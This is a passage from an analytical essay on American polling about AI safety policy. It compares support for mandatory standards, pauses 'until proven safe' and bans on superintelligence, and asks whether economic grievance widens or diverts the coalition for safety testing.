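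The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters support measures for safe deployment, not a ban or a free-for-all. The numbers support this, but the paired options leave out the middle ground. Someone who wants a two-year pause in development has to choose between standards, which may not slow anything down, and a ban, which sounds permanent. The CBS News poll suggests that many people with this view would have chosen a slowdown.

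The last row of the table does not necessarily conflict with Verasight's survey, in which more voters gave the main responsibility for AI safety to companies than to the government. A person can want the government to write the standards and companies to be responsible for meeting them, just as carmakers are responsible for brakes that meet a legal requirement. In the Fox News poll, where people could assign responsibility to more than one group, 54% gave a great deal of it to the tech industry and 51% to the federal government.

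### Superhuman AI and the words "until proven safe"

Support for stopping AI is much higher when the question concerns superhuman systems and doesn't offer standards as the alternative. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports an older YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans, also for the AI Policy Institute, in which 63% thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. That is three times the 21% who chose a ban over mandatory standards in June 2026. The gap isn't a precise measure of how much offering standards changes the result, because the surveys were taken far apart in time and a ban on superintelligence would still allow today's chatbots.

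Other pollsters attach a condition to a pause. In a survey of American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe (*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for controls on advanced AI.

The 64% is almost the same as the 63% who wanted superintelligence prevented with no such condition, though we might expect the condition to attract many more people, since it turns a prohibition into a delay. The comparison is rough because "advanced AI" covers more than superintelligence, so a pause on it would restrict more and may lose about as many supporters as the condition gains. To isolate the condition's effect, a pollster would have to ask random halves of the same sample the same question, with the condition for one half and without it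 for the other.

The condition clearly changes what a "yes" means. Someone who never wants superhuman AI can support a pause until it's proven safe, and so can an enthusiast who expects that proof next year. The 64% may include both, and they would disagree about ending the pause as soon as a company announced that its system had been proven safe.

Much would then depend on who judged the proof. When Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should determine the development of superhuman AI, their top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by the companies that build it. If those preferences became law, a company couldn't end the pause by vouching for its own product.

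In the same survey, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% of adults must have supported both this and an immediate pause, even though a pause would stop development rather than slow it. Many people probably use such questions to express a general wish for caution and would accept any of several cautious policies.

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until safety rules exist. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% of voters backed it in a September poll. This is slightly above the other two figures, but people could support the bill for the ban, the pause or the rules.

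*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI separately from support for banning it, and averages responses to several statements for each to reduce the influence of any single wording. The statements on slowing AI cover public campaigns and government regulation. Those on bans cover AI that is smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentience in robots. None of the statements mentions jobs or profits, so they present the technology itself as the subject, but people may still agree with them because they dislike the companies behind it.

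### Whether economic anger helps safety rules

Campaigners for safety rules can interpret these polls to mean that economic grievance brings them supporters they wouldn't otherwise have, or that it shifts attention from dangerous AI to jobs and money.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 45 of every 100 voters support mandatory testing because they fear dangerous AI. Another 25 don't fear it but resent the companies. If 10 of those 25 come to see testing as a way to restrain the companies, testing has majority support. But suppose Congress has time for only one AI bill. All 70 might like a tax on AI profits, so a politician counting supporters would choose the tax and leave testing for later.

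The first interpretation has some support. The Future of Life Institute asked people to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI, and the highest-rated ones concerned human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. Many people therefore worry about who will have power over AI as well as about human survival. But someone who fears concentrated power may be thinking of a dictator rather than of who profits from AI. The two causes can also share leaders, as Sanders and Casar each have a separate plan for sharing AI's gains.

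The AP-NORC results count against the simplest version of the second interpretation, because people who want workers protected still care about human control. But politicians can't act on as many priorities as survey respondents can support, and they can answer public anger with a retraining programme or a dividend without requiring anyone to test an AI model.

The closest experiments had mixed results. Heinrich and Witko's experiment with messages about work suggests that economic arguments can increase support for AI regulation, at least among people who know more about technology. But in the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the speech about job losses and tech tycoons increased support for constraints on big tech no more than the optimistic speech did. This fits the idea that economic arguments lead people to favor other policies, although the experiment didn't include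 safety tests as a policy option or mention loss of control.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that demand for rules was linked to perceived risk but not to occupation, which suggests that fear of harm is the stronger influence. Their result is stronger evidence against self-interest than against grievance, because people in any occupation can resent AI's profits.

AP-NORC, Verasight and Fox News reported results on jobs, safety, trust and responsibility, but not on whether people think AI's gains are fairly shared. Tech Newsday called economic fairness central to Americans' pessimism in the May Economist/YouGov poll, where 64% thought it unlikely that AI's gains would benefit everyone. In the same sample, 71% thought AI was moving too fast, so at least 35% held both views. That overlap doesn't show that doubts about who will benefit led people to think AI was moving too fast, and people can doubt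 that everyone will gain without thinking the outcome unfair.

An experiment could separate the two interpretations by randomly assigning people to read about AI escaping human control, job losses, unfair profits or an unrelated topic. Everyone would then rate mandatory testing, a pause and a ban, and choose the one AI bill they most wanted Congress to pass. If reading about unfair profits raised ratings of mandatory testing, economic grievance would be widening the coalition for it. If ratings stayed the same but fewer people chose testing as their one bill, economic grievance would be drawing attention away from it. Both could happen at once if testing's ratings rose but fewer people chose it.
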